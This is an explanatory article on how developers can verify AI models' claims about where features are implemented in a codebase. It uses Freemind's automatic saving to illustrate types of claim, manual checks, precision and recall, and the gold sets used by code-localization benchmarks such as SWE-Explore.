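# Checking What AI Models Say About Where Functionality Lives in a Codebase

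## What a claim about code location says

A location claim states that a named place in a codebase does or does not implement some functionality. Examples are "Automatic saving happens in MindMapMapModel.java" and "This program has no automatic saving." Developers need such claims whenever they work on code they did not write, and they now get many of them from AI models. They usually have to decide whether to believe a claim before they know the code.

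Programmers write software as text in source files. Much of that text consists of functions, which are named blocks of instructions. One function can run another by calling it by name, and a call graph maps which functions can call which others. A project's repository contains its files and the history of their changes. Even a medium-sized repository can hold thousands of functions. In *An Empirical Study of the Concept Assignment Problem*, Robillard, Shepherd and colleagues (2007) measured version 0.8.0 of Freemind, an open-source program for drawing mind maps, and found 5,388 functions in about 70,000 lines of code.

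Hardly anyone learns a large program by reading it through. Rajlich and Wilde (2002), in *The Role of Concepts in Program Comprehension*, observed that experienced programmers try to understand only what the task requires. In one of their case studies, making the web browser Mosaic handle a new type of audio file meant visiting 22 of its 984 functions, about 2%, before starting on the change. The difficulty is knowing which functions to visit. Dit, Revelle and colleagues, in *Feature Location in Source Code*, illustrate the usual predicament with a new developer called Alice, who has to fix a bug in a large codebase. The documentation is thin, she cannot ask the original developers, and she can think of no approach except searching by hand. Developers like Alice will have other questions too. Sillito (2006), in *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, watched newcomers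 and experienced industrial programmers at work and catalogued 44 types of question they asked about the code.

Alice would now probably ask a chatbot. In *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of how to guide novices through a new codebase, 19 of 40 participants named ChatGPT among their resources, 14 named Google and 3 named colleagues. If she used a coding agent, an AI model that searches, reads, edits and runs code by itself over many steps, she might not ask where anything is, since the agent has to find the relevant code before it edits. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI agents daily at work, for development or anything else, rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

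### Features and the code behind them

A feature is a program behaviour that a user can observe or trigger, such as automatic saving. Rubin and Chechik's *A Survey of Feature Location Techniques* adopts Rajlich and Chen's definition of a feature as a triple of name, intension and extension. The name is the label, such as "autosave". The intension is the feature's meaning, which a user could explain without having seen any code. The extension is the set of artifacts that implement the feature. Feature location goes from intension to extension by starting with a description of the behaviour and finding the code that produces it.

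Dit and colleagues define feature location less strictly, as finding an initial location where the first change should be made. Finding what else the change affects is a separate step called impact analysis. Anyone reading an AI model's answer should keep the two definitions apart, because "It's in saveInternal" can give a good starting point without accurately describing where the whole feature is.

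Under either definition, somebody has to connect a human idea to a piece of formal text. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993) named this problem in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*. Their example is a program that "reserves an airline seat". The code requests a seat on a flight, tests whether it is available and calls a function named "reserve". A computer would run it just as well if every name in it were gibberish. Biggerstaff and colleagues argued that, beyond generic operations such as sorting, no algorithm can map code to human concepts with complete confidence. People do it by combining clues such as names, comments, which statements stand together, and what programs of that kind usually contain, so they reach a plausible judgement that can be wrong. The code alone does not settle the matter because, according to Rajlich (2009) in *Intensions are a key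 to program comprehension*, a program contains the code that implements a concept (its extension) but usually not the concept's meaning (its intension).

### Automatic saving in Freemind

Rubin and Chechik work through the problem using Freemind's automatic saving as an example. Freemind is written in Java, where functions are called methods and belong to classes. Each class has a constructor, a method that runs when the program creates an object of that class.

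The class MindMapMapModel represents a mind map. Its constructor reads four settings, including how often to save and where to put the files, and then schedules a task called doAutomaticSave on a timer. When the timer fires, it starts the task's run() method, which calls saveInternal to perform the save. When the user saves by hand, that action triggers actionPerformed, which calls save(File), which also calls saveInternal.

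| No. | Method | Calls | Part of automatic saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doAutomaticSave.run() | 3 | yes |
| 2 | doAutomaticSave constructor | none | yes |
| 3 | MindMapMapModel.saveInternal(File, boolean) | 5 | yes |
| 4 | MindMapMapModel constructor | 2 | yes |
| 5 | FreeMindNodeModel.save(Writer, MindMapMapModel) | 6 | no |
| 6 | FreeMindEdgeModel.save() | none | no |
| 7 | MindMapMapModel.save(File) | 3, 4 | no |
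| 8 | MindMapController.actionPerformed(ActionEvent) | 4, 7 and 24 others | no |

The last column is Rubin and Chechik's judgement, and others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. They include saveInternal, although manual saving also needs it, and leave out methods 5 and 6, although both run at every automatic save. One technique in their survey would select the methods a programmer must remove or alter to take the feature out. Another distinguishes functions that only one feature uses, like run(), from functions that merely take part in that feature.

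### Six types of claim

An answer to "where does Freemind save automatically?" can contain six types of claim, any of which can sound right but be false: that a particular place in the code exists, that it implements the feature, that it is the only place that does, that one piece of code calls another, that some code is never used, or that no such functionality exists.

A fabricated location is a file, function or line range that a model cites but that does not exist. A made-up AutoSaveManager.java would look plausible in almost any Java project. A one-letter error can also produce a name that does not exist. Rubin and Chechik's text at one point has "MindMapMapMode" where their diagram has MindMapMapModel, and a reader could easily miss the error because the class is in a package named mindmapmode.

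An answer can also name a place that exists but does something else. For example, "automatic saving is in MindMapMapModel.save(File)" names a real method in the right class, with the right verb in its name. FreeMind's documentation page *Class MindMapMapModel* describes the method with the words "Return the success of saving". But save(File) handles only the saves that a user asks for. A fix there would not affect automatic saves, because run() calls saveInternal directly.

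A true claim about where code is located often comes with the further claim that "it is the only place." "Automatic saving is in the doAutomaticSave class" is correct but incomplete. Adding "only" makes it false, because the task would never start without the MindMapMapModel constructor and would save nothing without saveInternal. Part of the feature is not in Java. FreeMind's *Preferences* page lists Automatic Save among the options of version 0.9.0 and names two property files, outside the source code, where the program stores the user's choices. Someone who wants FreeMind to save more often may therefore not need to change any methods.

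This kind of scatter is common. According to a University of British Columbia page on the text editor jEdit, at least 9 methods implement the autosave feature, and only 4 of them belong to the class named Autosave. Rajlich and Wilde report a study of a testing tool of about 10,000 lines, in which 19 of 24 concepts from the user manual had code in two or more files, and two of those had code in nine.

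A claim that one piece of code calls another is wrong if the first only schedules the second to run later. The MindMapMapModel constructor, for example, sets up automatic saving by putting a task on a timer. The claim that it calls run() therefore sounds right but is false, and a developer who believed it would expect a save as soon as a map opens. Calling also differs from reachability, which is whether running the program can ever get from one place in the code to another. The method actionPerformed can reach saveInternal through save(File), but it doesn't call saveInternal directly.

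The same timer makes run() look like dead code. Static analysis derives facts about a program from its text without running it, and a simple static search finds no calls to run(). The method is central to the feature, but someone who sees no calls to it could easily conclude that it is never used. One of the location techniques in Rubin and Chechik's survey drops run() from its output for this reason.

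The remaining claim, that no such functionality exists, is false, but an honest search in two sensible places would support it. Robillard and colleagues, who studied the same feature before Rubin and Chechik did, called it "Autosave". A text search for that word matches none of the method names in the table, nor any of the four settings that the constructor reads, which all use some form of "automatic save". Rajlich and Wilde list synonyms among the standard weaknesses of text search, along with homonyms, such as the "save" in save(File). The class documentation lists methods for saving a map as HTML, RTF and plain text but doesn't mention automatic saving, perhaps because Java's documentation tool skips private code by default.

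### Precision and recall

Many answers are partly right, and researchers score them with two fractions. They first fix a gold set, the list of code places that counts as the right answer. Then:

- precision = correct places named ÷ all places named
- recall = correct places named ÷ all places in the gold set

If Rubin and Chechik's four methods are the gold set and a model answers "run(), the doAutomaticSave constructor and save(File)", two of the three places it names are correct. Its precision is therefore 2/3, or 67%. It found two of the four gold methods, so its recall is 2/4, or 50%.

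Rubin and Chechik also work out by hand what pre-chatbot techniques would return for these eight methods. Scoring some of those outputs the same way helps show how the two numbers vary. Because the example is tiny, these scores are only illustrations and give little evidence of how the techniques perform on whole programs.

| Answer | Methods named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model answer | 1, 2, 7 | 67% | 50% |
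| Methods whose names resemble the query "automatic save file" | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50% | 50% |
| The same, with a stricter cut-off | 1, 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Search for verb–object pairs, with the user refining the query | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 80% | 100% |
| Methods affected if someone removed 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 | 60% | 75% |

Readers of an answer can notice poor precision more easily than poor recall. Someone who opens save(File) may see that it has nothing to do with a timer, but the answer doesn't point the reader to any code it omits. The answer "1, 2", for example, is entirely correct but omits half the feature.

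Both numbers are also only as reliable as the gold set, and people disagree considerably about what belongs in one. Robillard and colleagues asked three programmers to list the methods and fields belonging to Freemind's automatic saving. They told the programmers to include whatever would be useful for someone modifying the feature later to know, up to about 20 items. The lists had 10, 3 and 14 items and covered 15 different places in total, 2 of which appeared on all three lists.

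For each pair of lists, Robillard and colleagues divided twice the number of shared items by the combined length of the lists. This equals the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one person's list as the answer and the other's as the gold set. The average was 47% for automatic saving and 34% over all 16 features. For one feature, undoing the creation of a node, three people named 28 places between them with no overlap. The volunteers spent about an hour on unfamiliar programs, and the project's own maintainers might agree more. Still, a model that scores 50% against one person's list may do about as well as another person would.

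### Judging an answer without knowing the code

Someone who had worked on Freemind would probably reject "automatic saving is in save(File)" at once, because they would remember the timer. The person who asks has no such memory, so they cannot judge the answer by recognising it. This is the oversight problem for location claims, and it predates AI models. Rubin and Chechik advised that highly automated techniques suit users who know the code and can complete a rough first result themselves. They thought users who cannot rely on their own understanding should probably choose a more effective technique and accept the extra work of operating it. *LACY* (2026), a paper on introducing developers to a codebase, cites research suggesting that AI tools are likewise more helpful to developers who already understand the codebase than to newcomers who need to learn it.

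A newcomer who opens the cited file to see whether it looks right relies on the clues that Biggerstaff and colleagues listed, especially names and comments, and a model that reads code relies on the same ones. If a misleading name led the model to save(File), it is likely to mislead the newcomer too. The newcomer needs evidence that does not depend on the name, such as a trace of what runs when the timer fires. The effort needed to get that evidence varies a lot between the six types of claim.

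A coding agent may edit code without stating where the functionality is. For example, a reviewer might see a sensible edit to save(File), described as a fix for automatic saving. The edit can fix automatic saving only if automatic saves go through that method, and the edited lines don't show whether they do.

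## Which claims are cheap to check, and how

FreeMind's documentation lists the class MindMapMapModel and its two constructors, which is enough to show that the class exists, because a single example proves that something exists. The same page can't show that automatic saving happens only in MindMapMapModel, because evidence against that claim could be in any of the program's 5,388 functions or outside its code.

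"Only here", "never used" and "nowhere" all mean that something is absent from part or all of the codebase, so one counterexample disproves such a claim. A search that finds no counterexample proves the claim only if it would have found any that existed.

Some claims about a whole repository are easy to check, so the size of the codebase is not the main difficulty. A search of the file names can check "There is no AutoSaveManager.java" in seconds, because the name is exact and the list of files is complete. "There is no automatic saving" is much harder to check, because a newcomer doesn't know what the programmers called it or how they made it work. Claims such as "save(File) implements automatic saving" or "run() calls saveInternal" fall in between. They concern one place, but someone has to read or run the code there.

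### What defeats a simple search

Programmers often search for the wrong word. Dit and colleagues call this the vocabulary problem and describe the chance that a programmer's search terms match the wording of unfamiliar code as "relatively low". A broader word also matches irrelevant code. In Rubin and Chechik's Freemind example, "save" occurs in the full names of six of the example's eight methods, but only three of those six belong to automatic saving, and the constructor that starts the timer is not among them.

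Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, measured this noise by asking AI agents to list every call to a given function. On five functions from a Python library, 76% of the calls reported by agents limited to text search were correct. Agents that used a "find references" command, which works from the program's structure, reported no false calls. On a function called parseAccept in another project, text search had a precision of only 7% because the name matched so much unrelated text. With either tool, agents found about two thirds of the calls, which Xu attributes to agents not searching thoroughly enough. The study was small, but it suggests that a list of callers with no false entries can still miss a third of the calls.

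Some connections between pieces of code don't appear in the text, or appear in a form that a search can't interpret. One cause is dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses between several versions of a method while it runs. FreeMind's *Class MapAdapter* page lists four direct subclasses, one for each kind of map. A line that calls a method on a MapAdapter looks the same whichever kind of map is open, but it may run a different version of the method.

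Reflection, in which a program looks up code by a name it holds as text, is harder still. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a small Java example that stores the word "Target" in a variable, looks up the class of that name, creates an object from it and calls the object's hello() method. OPAL, a tool that builds call graphs, leaves out the call to hello() because it resolves only names written as constants at the point of lookup. It gives no warning, so a user could easily conclude that hello() is unreachable.

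The name may also be in a configuration file. FreeMind (2004) shipped a settings file that lists, by full class name, three "modes" for the program to load at startup, including MindMapMode. Someone who searched only the Java files for code that creates a MindMapMode could find none and wrongly call the class dead. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case with Xerces, a program that reads XML files. The test program used a system setting to name the Xerces class to load, then created an instance of it by reflection. This alone caused several analysis tools to produce an empty call graph for Xerces's core code.

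Configuration can also switch features off. *Mapping features to source code in dynamically configured avionics software* (Ouellet, Gauthier and colleagues, 2012) describes aircraft software in which configuration variables control whether specific features are active. The claim that such a program "doesn't do X" may be true of one installation even though the code can do X.

Finally, some code isn't in the repository because a build step writes it later. Java even creates some hidden classes while a program runs. Searching a fresh copy of the repository will, at best, find the template or instructions for generating such code.

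### Why no tool can decide reachability exactly

A claim that code is "never used" is often a claim about reachability. *Get Me Here* (Barnett, DeLine and colleagues, 2014) cites a lab study by LaToza and Myers in which misunderstandings about reachability caused half of the erroneous changes that participants made. No tool can determine reachability correctly for every program.

No tool can always tell whether a program can reach a given line. If one could, you could add a line to the end of any program and run the tool on that line. The program reaches it only if everything before it finishes, so the tool could tell whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a tool existed, someone could write a program that runs the tool on itself and does the opposite of what the tool reports, running forever if the result is "it stops" and stopping if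 the result is "it runs forever", so either result would be wrong.

This means that every general tool has to give up or approximate somewhere, though exact answers are still possible for many programs. Get Me Here, the tool Barnett and colleagues built, looks for a run of the program that reaches a line the developer picks. To make sure the search ends, they allowed each path at most one pass through each loop and one recursive call (a function calling itself). They tried the tool on 2,025 lines in three C# programs. It hit its limit without an answer on 21% of the lines in a Tetris game, 5% in a calculator and 4% in a toy shop's website.

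Even a definite "unreachable" result depends on where the analysis starts. The tool labeled 926 of the 1,278 lines it tried in the toy shop unreachable, largely because the code standing in for the site's visitors never used some of the site's functions.

Call graph tools involve a tradeoff between including false calls and missing real ones. Rubin and Chechik describe static analysis as over-approximating, because it includes behavior that can't happen, and dynamic analysis as under-approximating, because it covers only the runs that someone tried. Helm and colleagues found that static call graphs both include false calls and miss real ones. For Batik, a graphics program, one algorithm assumed that a call could run the matching method in any subclass. It captured 93% of the calls seen in real runs, but its graph had about 5 million calls, and the runs confirmed fewer than 1% of them. A more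 selective algorithm in the same tool produced about 129,000 calls, of which the runs confirmed 22%, but it captured only 58% of the calls seen in the runs. The true precision of both is probably higher, because the runs exercised only 27% of Batik's branches.

The missing calls matter more to anyone about to delete "dead" code. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 88% on real Java programs. One of the main causes of missed calls was that Java itself starts some calls, with no matching call in the program's own code. JavaScript has the same problem. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), by Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, reports that one analysis missed 15,060 calls that occurred when the test programs were run.

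### Five manual checks on Freemind

Dit and colleagues sort most feature location techniques into three families. Textual techniques analyze words, static techniques analyze the program's structure, and dynamic techniques analyze the program as it runs. The checks a developer can do by hand fall into the same families.

Suppose a developer asks a model where Freemind implements automatic saving, and the model wrongly answers MindMapMapModel.save(File). The developer has the source code and can run the program.

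A text search is the obvious first check. Searching for "automatic save", with a space, finds a comment in the MindMapMapModel constructor, and "automatic_save", with an underscore, finds all four settings that the constructor reads. Searching for "autosave" doesn't help. This check takes about a minute and makes the answer look doubtful, because the comment and settings are next to a timer that is missing from the answer. It won't find saveInternal, because that name doesn't include the word "automatic".

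One static check is to jump from a name to its definition, which most code editors can do. One jump from the constructor's scheduling statement leads to the doAutomaticSave class, where the developer can confirm that run() exists and calls saveInternal. Jumping works less well under dynamic dispatch, where it may lead to a general declaration and leave the developer to guess which version runs.

Editors can also list a method's callers. The list for saveInternal should contain run() and save(File), so both automatic saves and the user's saves go through it. The list for save(File) should contain only actionPerformed, which handles the user's commands. If that list is complete, automatic saves don't go through save(File) and the model's answer is wrong. The list for run() will be empty because the timer calls it rather than the program's own code. Searching for uses of the class doAutomaticSave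 instead leads back to the constructor.

It is hard to tell whether such a list is complete by looking at it. Xu found that one widely used Python tool, when freshly started, returned only one result for a function, its definition. Waiting 40 seconds didn't help, but after Xu opened all the source files, the tool returned 14 results. Another tool found 5 of 15. These lists also leave out comments and text strings by design, so a text search for the exact name is a useful second check before deleting or renaming a method.

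A breakpoint, which pauses a program when it reaches a chosen line, gives dynamic evidence. The developer sets one in run() and one in save(File), shortens the time between automatic saves, reopens the map so that the constructor reads the new setting, makes an edit and waits. Freemind should pause in run() and not in save(File), and a saved file should still appear. Saving by hand afterwards should trigger the breakpoint in save(File), which confirms that the breakpoint works. The result doesn't depend on the methods' names. But a breakpoint shows only what happened during that test, and code can run during a feature without being specific to it. For example, a breakpoint in FreeMindNodeModel.save would also pause Freemind during an automatic save, because that method writes out the map's contents for every kind of save.

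The last check is to disable some code in a scratch copy and try the feature. If the developer empties save(File), manual saving should fail and automatic saving should still work. Removing the scheduling statement should stop only automatic saving, and emptying saveInternal should stop both. This is also a dynamic check, but unlike a breakpoint, it tests whether the feature needs the code. Disabling almost anything that Freemind needs to start will also stop automatic saving, so the developer has to confirm that other features still work. And if two places in the code can each do the job, disabling one of them changes nothing, which makes it look irrelevant.

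Static checks take seconds once the editor has indexed the code. Dynamic checks take minutes if the program already builds and runs, but getting an unfamiliar project building and running can take longer than all the checks together.

### Software Reconnaissance

A breakpoint tests a place that somebody has already suggested. Software Reconnaissance, which Wilde and Scully described in 1995, can suggest places itself. The developer runs the program with the feature and without it while a tool records which code runs, and then subtracts one record from the other. Le Gear, in *Chapter 4 Software Reconnaissance*, part of a PhD thesis, sets out the sets of code that the technique computes for a feature f:

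- potentially involved = code that ran in at least one test that uses f
- indispensably involved = code that ran in every test that uses f
- uniquely involved = potentially involved code, minus code that ran in any test that doesn't use f

The uniquely involved code is a good place to start reading, and the indispensably involved code gives the context. Two tests can be enough, one that uses the feature and one that doesn't, and fewer, simpler tests generally work better. Test suites written to catch bugs are often unsuitable because a single test may use many features at once.

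The choice of runs matters a great deal on Freemind. Rubin and Chechik compare a run with an automatic save to a run with a manual save. Both runs use saveInternal and the two methods that write out the map, so the comparison removes these methods. It also removes the constructors of MindMapMapModel and doAutomaticSave, since they run whenever a map opens. That leaves run(), which has 100% precision and 25% recall against the four-method gold set.

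Suppose the developer instead compared the automatic save with a run that never opened a map. In the eight-method example, the two runs would have no methods in common, so the result would be all six methods that an automatic save uses. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would drop to 67%. In the full program, the result would also include everything else that opening a map involves.

Le Gear reports from case studies that the technique can't identify code that always runs, and that it works only for features the user can control. Automatic saving in FreeMind barely meets the second condition, since a timer triggers it but the user can make it happen earlier or later by changing options in the preferences.

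Combining families can offset some of their individual weaknesses. Dit, Revelle and Poshyvanyk describe one such combination in *Integrating Information Retrieval, Execution and Link Analysis Algorithms to Improve Feature Location*. It records one run that uses the feature, then does a textual search of only the methods that ran. A developer can do much the same by hand, using a coverage tool to record the run.

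### Which check to try first

| Claim | Cheapest useful check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| This place exists | Search for the exact file or method name | Whether the code there does what the answer says |
| It implements the feature | Set a breakpoint there and trigger the feature | Whether the code is specific to the feature or merely runs along with it |
| It is the only place | Search for several synonyms, hoping to find a second place | Parts with unrelated names, such as saveInternal, and settings in files outside the search |
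| A calls B | Jump to A and read it | Which version of B runs under dynamic dispatch, and calls made by reflection |
| This code is never used | List its callers, then search for its exact name | Calls by timers, by reflection with a name the program assembles, or from other repositories |
| No such functionality exists | Look for it in the running program and its menus, then search for synonyms | Features that are switched off or have no visible effect |

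These checks are better at disproving than proving claims like "only place", "never used" or "no such functionality". For example, it takes a few seconds to find the Automatic Save group in FreeMind's preferences, which disproves "Freemind has no automatic saving". If the group weren't there, the claim could still be true or false.

### When a check is worth the time

Nobody can afford to run every check on every claim. A simple rule is that a check pays when

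p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check reveals this if so, L is the loss from acting on the false claim, and c is the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the developer pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, from the errors that the check misses. The difference between the two is p × d × L − c.

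If, for illustration, one claim in ten is false (p = 0.1), the check catches 80% of false claims (d = 0.8), and acting on a false claim wastes 5 hours (L = 5), then p × d × L = 0.4 hours, so the check is worth doing if it takes less than 24 minutes. For an "only here" claim, a quick search might catch only 30% of the errors. With the same p and L, that lowers the limit to 9 minutes.

Real checks can take longer than that. Barnett and colleagues asked professional developers to find out how a 650-line calculator could produce a particular error message. The developers took about 16 minutes on average and up to 33. With a limit of 24 minutes, the average search would have been worthwhile, but the longest would not.

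A second check is worth less than the first. If a claim passes the check in the example, the chance that it is false falls from 10% to about 2%. Another check that catches 80% of the remaining false claims is then worth about 5 minutes, and one that relies on the same clues as the first may catch almost none. The rule also assumes that a check never rejects a true claim. If it sometimes does, c should include the time spent on false alarms. Automating the checks can reduce c to almost nothing, and d falls when a person checks in a hurry.

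### Checking a sample

An AI model asked to document a codebase may produce hundreds of claims. Checking a random sample helps estimate how many are false, but small samples are less informative than people tend to expect. Suppose a developer checks 20 claims at random and finds all of them true. If a fraction q of all the claims were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)²⁰. This equals 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. So the 95% upper bound on the share of false claims is still about 14%.

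Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 claims, all true, and getting it below 1% would take 299. One false claim among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. These samples are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the checks catch every false claim. If they catch only 80%, a result in which all 20 claims pass is compatible with about 17% of claims being false.

The sample also has to resemble the claims the developer cares about. Twenty correct file names are very weak evidence that "nothing else uses this function" is true, so it makes sense to take a separate sample of the types of claim that take more work to check.

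### How an error reaches a real system

A false location claim usually damages a finished product only if the person relying on it doesn't notice that it's false and the project's tests and reviewers don't catch the resulting mistake. A mistake that the available tests don't reveal is called a silent defect.

Estimating each chance separately and multiplying them can be misleading. If 10% of claims are false, people miss 20% of the false ones, and tests and review together miss 30% of the resulting errors (these numbers are also illustrative), this method gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 6 errors per 1,000 claims.

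That calculation is valid only if the errors that people miss are no harder for tests and reviewers to catch than the others. Suppose instead that half of the false claims are obvious and always caught, while the other half rest on a misleading name. People miss 40% of the misleading ones, and tests and review miss 60%. The averages over all false claims are still 20% and 30%, but the share that gets through is now 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.012, or 12 per 1,000, twice as many as before. The correct third factor is the chance that tests and review miss an error that a person has already missed, which can't be calculated from their average miss rate over all errors.

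The chances are likely to be linked in this way because a name like save(File) can mislead the reviewer as easily as it misled the model and the developer. A coding agent that edits save(File) may also write a test for its change, and that test will probably call save(File) directly and pass. The chances could also be linked in the other direction, for instance if reviewers look harder at changes they know nobody has checked. A test that opens a map, waits for the timer and checks the saved file for the effect of the fix would catch the mistake, because it doesn't depend on anyone having found the right method.

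## Benchmarks that test whether models find the right code

To decide whether a check is worth the effort, a developer needs a rough estimate of p, the chance that the claim is false. Benchmarks seem like the obvious source. In a typical benchmark, a model gets a repository and an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with the project, and has to name the relevant code. A program then scores the answer against a gold set. Many of the issues come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub, or from one of its successors. Each issue comes with the fix that the project's developers accepted and with tests that can check a new fix.

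Recent scores for capable models range from under 15% to over 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the gold sets, so a score means little unless you know which code the benchmark counted as correct.

### Where gold sets come from

People can read a program and list the relevant places by hand, as three programmers did for Freemind in Robillard and colleagues' study. Such lists often disagree, but they are the only option when nobody recorded a change to the code. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MULocBench, a set of 1,100 issues from 46 Python projects. For 321 of them, the only evidence of the solution is a comment. One commenter had got a program working by changing a line in "ui.py", which the researchers traced to line 203 of modules/ui.py. Another had changed a version number in a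 configuration file. Labels based on comments can therefore include places outside the source code, but a comment is evidence only that one change worked for one person.

Most benchmarks save effort by treating whatever code the accepted fix changed as the correct answer. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its gold sets this way, and they average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per issue. Such sets are too narrow for testing whether a model can find where a feature is implemented. Suppose somebody fixed a bug in Freemind's automatic saving by changing one line of run(). The gold set would contain only run(), and a model that also named saveInternal and the constructor would lose precision even though both are part of the feature.

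A gold set like this also penalises a model that fixes the bug in a different place, though this may not happen often. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 issues that two or more models had solved, and in 93.7% of them the successful fixes changed exactly the same functions. They point out that these were the easier issues, since an issue that no model solved has no successful fixes to compare.

Fixes can also be too broad, because developers tend to change tests and release notes along with the code. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers to 19 issues from Ansible, a server administration tool, against two gold sets: SWE-bench Pro's curated list of 63 files and the full list of 171 files that the fixes touched. Of the 108 extra files, 89 were tests and 16 were changelog entries. The larger set included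 53 files that the fixes had created, which an agent searching the old code could only have guessed at.

The choice of list reversed the ranking of two models. Against the curated list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.47 and the coding agent Codex 5.5 High had 0.42, although Sonnet answered without seeing the repository (the next section covers what models remember). Against the longer list, Codex scored 0.52 and Sonnet 0.27.

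Even the curated list included 14 documentation files. Fattha and colleagues' own agents and Codex missed 73% of these, compared with 15% to 44% of code files, depending on the kind. Missing a manual page is a real omission for somebody about to change how Ansible behaves, but a developer who only wants to know where the behaviour is implemented wouldn't count it as an error.

*ContextBench* (2026) describes a slower method, in which experienced developers started from the accepted fix for each of 1,136 issues and traced function calls, inheritance and data flow to mark the code needed to write the fix. To test whether they had marked enough, they gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it try the fix five times. If any attempt succeeded, a second developer removed code that looked redundant. If all five failed, two more developers did their own tracing and the three settled on a final version.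 The tracing took about 40 minutes per issue on average.

This gives a model credit for reading code that explains the fix but that the fix doesn't change. However, the developers knew the fix when they started, so their gold sets leave out whatever a person would have to read to find it. A model that relied on different but equally good evidence would also score badly. *ContextBench* repeated the tracing for 82 issues with alternative fixes, and the resulting gold sets overlapped by 95%. This was a fairly mild test because the alternatives were equivalent to the original fixes.

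The last method uses successful agent runs. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind MULocBench) kept only issues that strong models had solved at least twice. The team then built a gold set from the lines that every successful run had read. If one run read lines 40 to 80 of a file and another read lines 60 to 100, lines 60 to 80 went into the set. A model suggested additions from the remaining lines, and the team checked the result by hand.

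Reading a line isn't the same as needing it. If every successful agent opens a long file to look at one function, the whole file can end up in the gold set unless the person checking removes it. And code that only one of the runs relied on may be left out. The resulting gold sets are much larger than the others:

| Gold set | What it contains | Average size per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Functions that the fix changed | 1.4 files, 2.1 functions |
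| ContextBench | Code that experts traced from the fix | 4.0 files, about 460 lines |
| SWE-Explore | Lines that several successful agents read | 4.3 files, 1,578 lines |

### SWE-Explore and the lines that matter

SWE-Explore, published in June 2026, covers 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten languages, although 547 of them are in Python. An agent doesn't have to fix the issue, only return the five regions of code it considers most relevant, in order, each with a file name and line range.

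For 150 of the issues, Zhang and colleagues then gave a repair agent only the regions that another agent had chosen, blanked out all other lines and hid all other files, and counted how often its fix passed the project's tests. All the coding agents in this table ran on GPT-5.4. CoSIL and OrcaLoca are research systems built to locate code, and TF-IDF is a traditional keyword search.

| Source of the regions | Gold files touched | Gold lines found | Precision by line | Issues solved in the repair test |
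|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gold set itself | 92% | 95% | 100% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 58% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 52% | 50.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 64% | 15% | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 60% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 65% | 18% | 49% | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 13% | 3% | 30% | 45.3% |
| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 58% | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF | 14% | 5% | 12% | 26.0% |
| Random regions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

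The gold set doesn't score 100% against itself because some gold sets have up to 15 regions and an answer can have only five. One caption in the paper lists GPT-5.4 as the only repair model, but the text describes an average over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average is more likely, since 59.7% of 150 issues isn't a whole number.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports the main finding as general coding agents covering only 14 to 19 percent of the lines that matter. The percentages are correct, but "the lines that matter" is a loose description of lines that several successful agents read, most of which are in code that the fix didn't change. The average gold set of these lines spans 4.3 files, while the average fix changed 1.4.

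The answers were also short. For Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and AweAgent, recall is the same for the whole answer as for its first 500 lines, so hardly any of their answers can have been longer than that. A 500-line answer covers less than a third of a 1,578-line gold set at best. Even the gold set itself, cut off at 500 lines, would score only 58% on average. An agent that picks five compact regions, as the task encourages, will have low recall almost regardless of how well it picks them.

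An answer can include the faulty line and still get an oddly low line score, as one of the paper's examples shows. A function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn multiplied two large integers in its return statement and overflowed. The gold set has 26 lines, made up of lines 850 to 870 of the source file and five lines of a test file. Claude Code returned lines 787 to 859, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the body of the faulty function, along with the right part of the test file and some other code. Its recall was 58% because it missed 11 gold lines, 860 to 870, which come after the end of the function. Codex returned lines 852 to 859, the tightest range around the faulty statement, and scored lower, at 50%.

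The repair test is better evidence because it measures whether the missing lines mattered. The repair agent solved about 50% of the issues with Codex's or Mini-SWE-Agent's choices, and 59.7% with the gold set. So less than a fifth of the gold lines were enough to solve about five sixths as many issues. The gap of about 14 issues out of 150 suggests that some of the missing lines did matter.

CoSIL closed that gap, finding 79% of the gold lines. It follows connections between pieces of code and sometimes returns whole files. Reading more seems to help, at least when the reader is a model that can handle the extra code, but a person checking the answer might prefer Codex's eight lines.

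Zhang and colleagues also showed the repair agent only part of the gold set. On the easier issues, the agent rarely succeeded with half of the gold regions or fewer, and its success rate jumped when it saw somewhere between half and three quarters of them. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once most of the right code was visible. The general agents could choose which gold regions they touched, and they touched about half, which is near that threshold.

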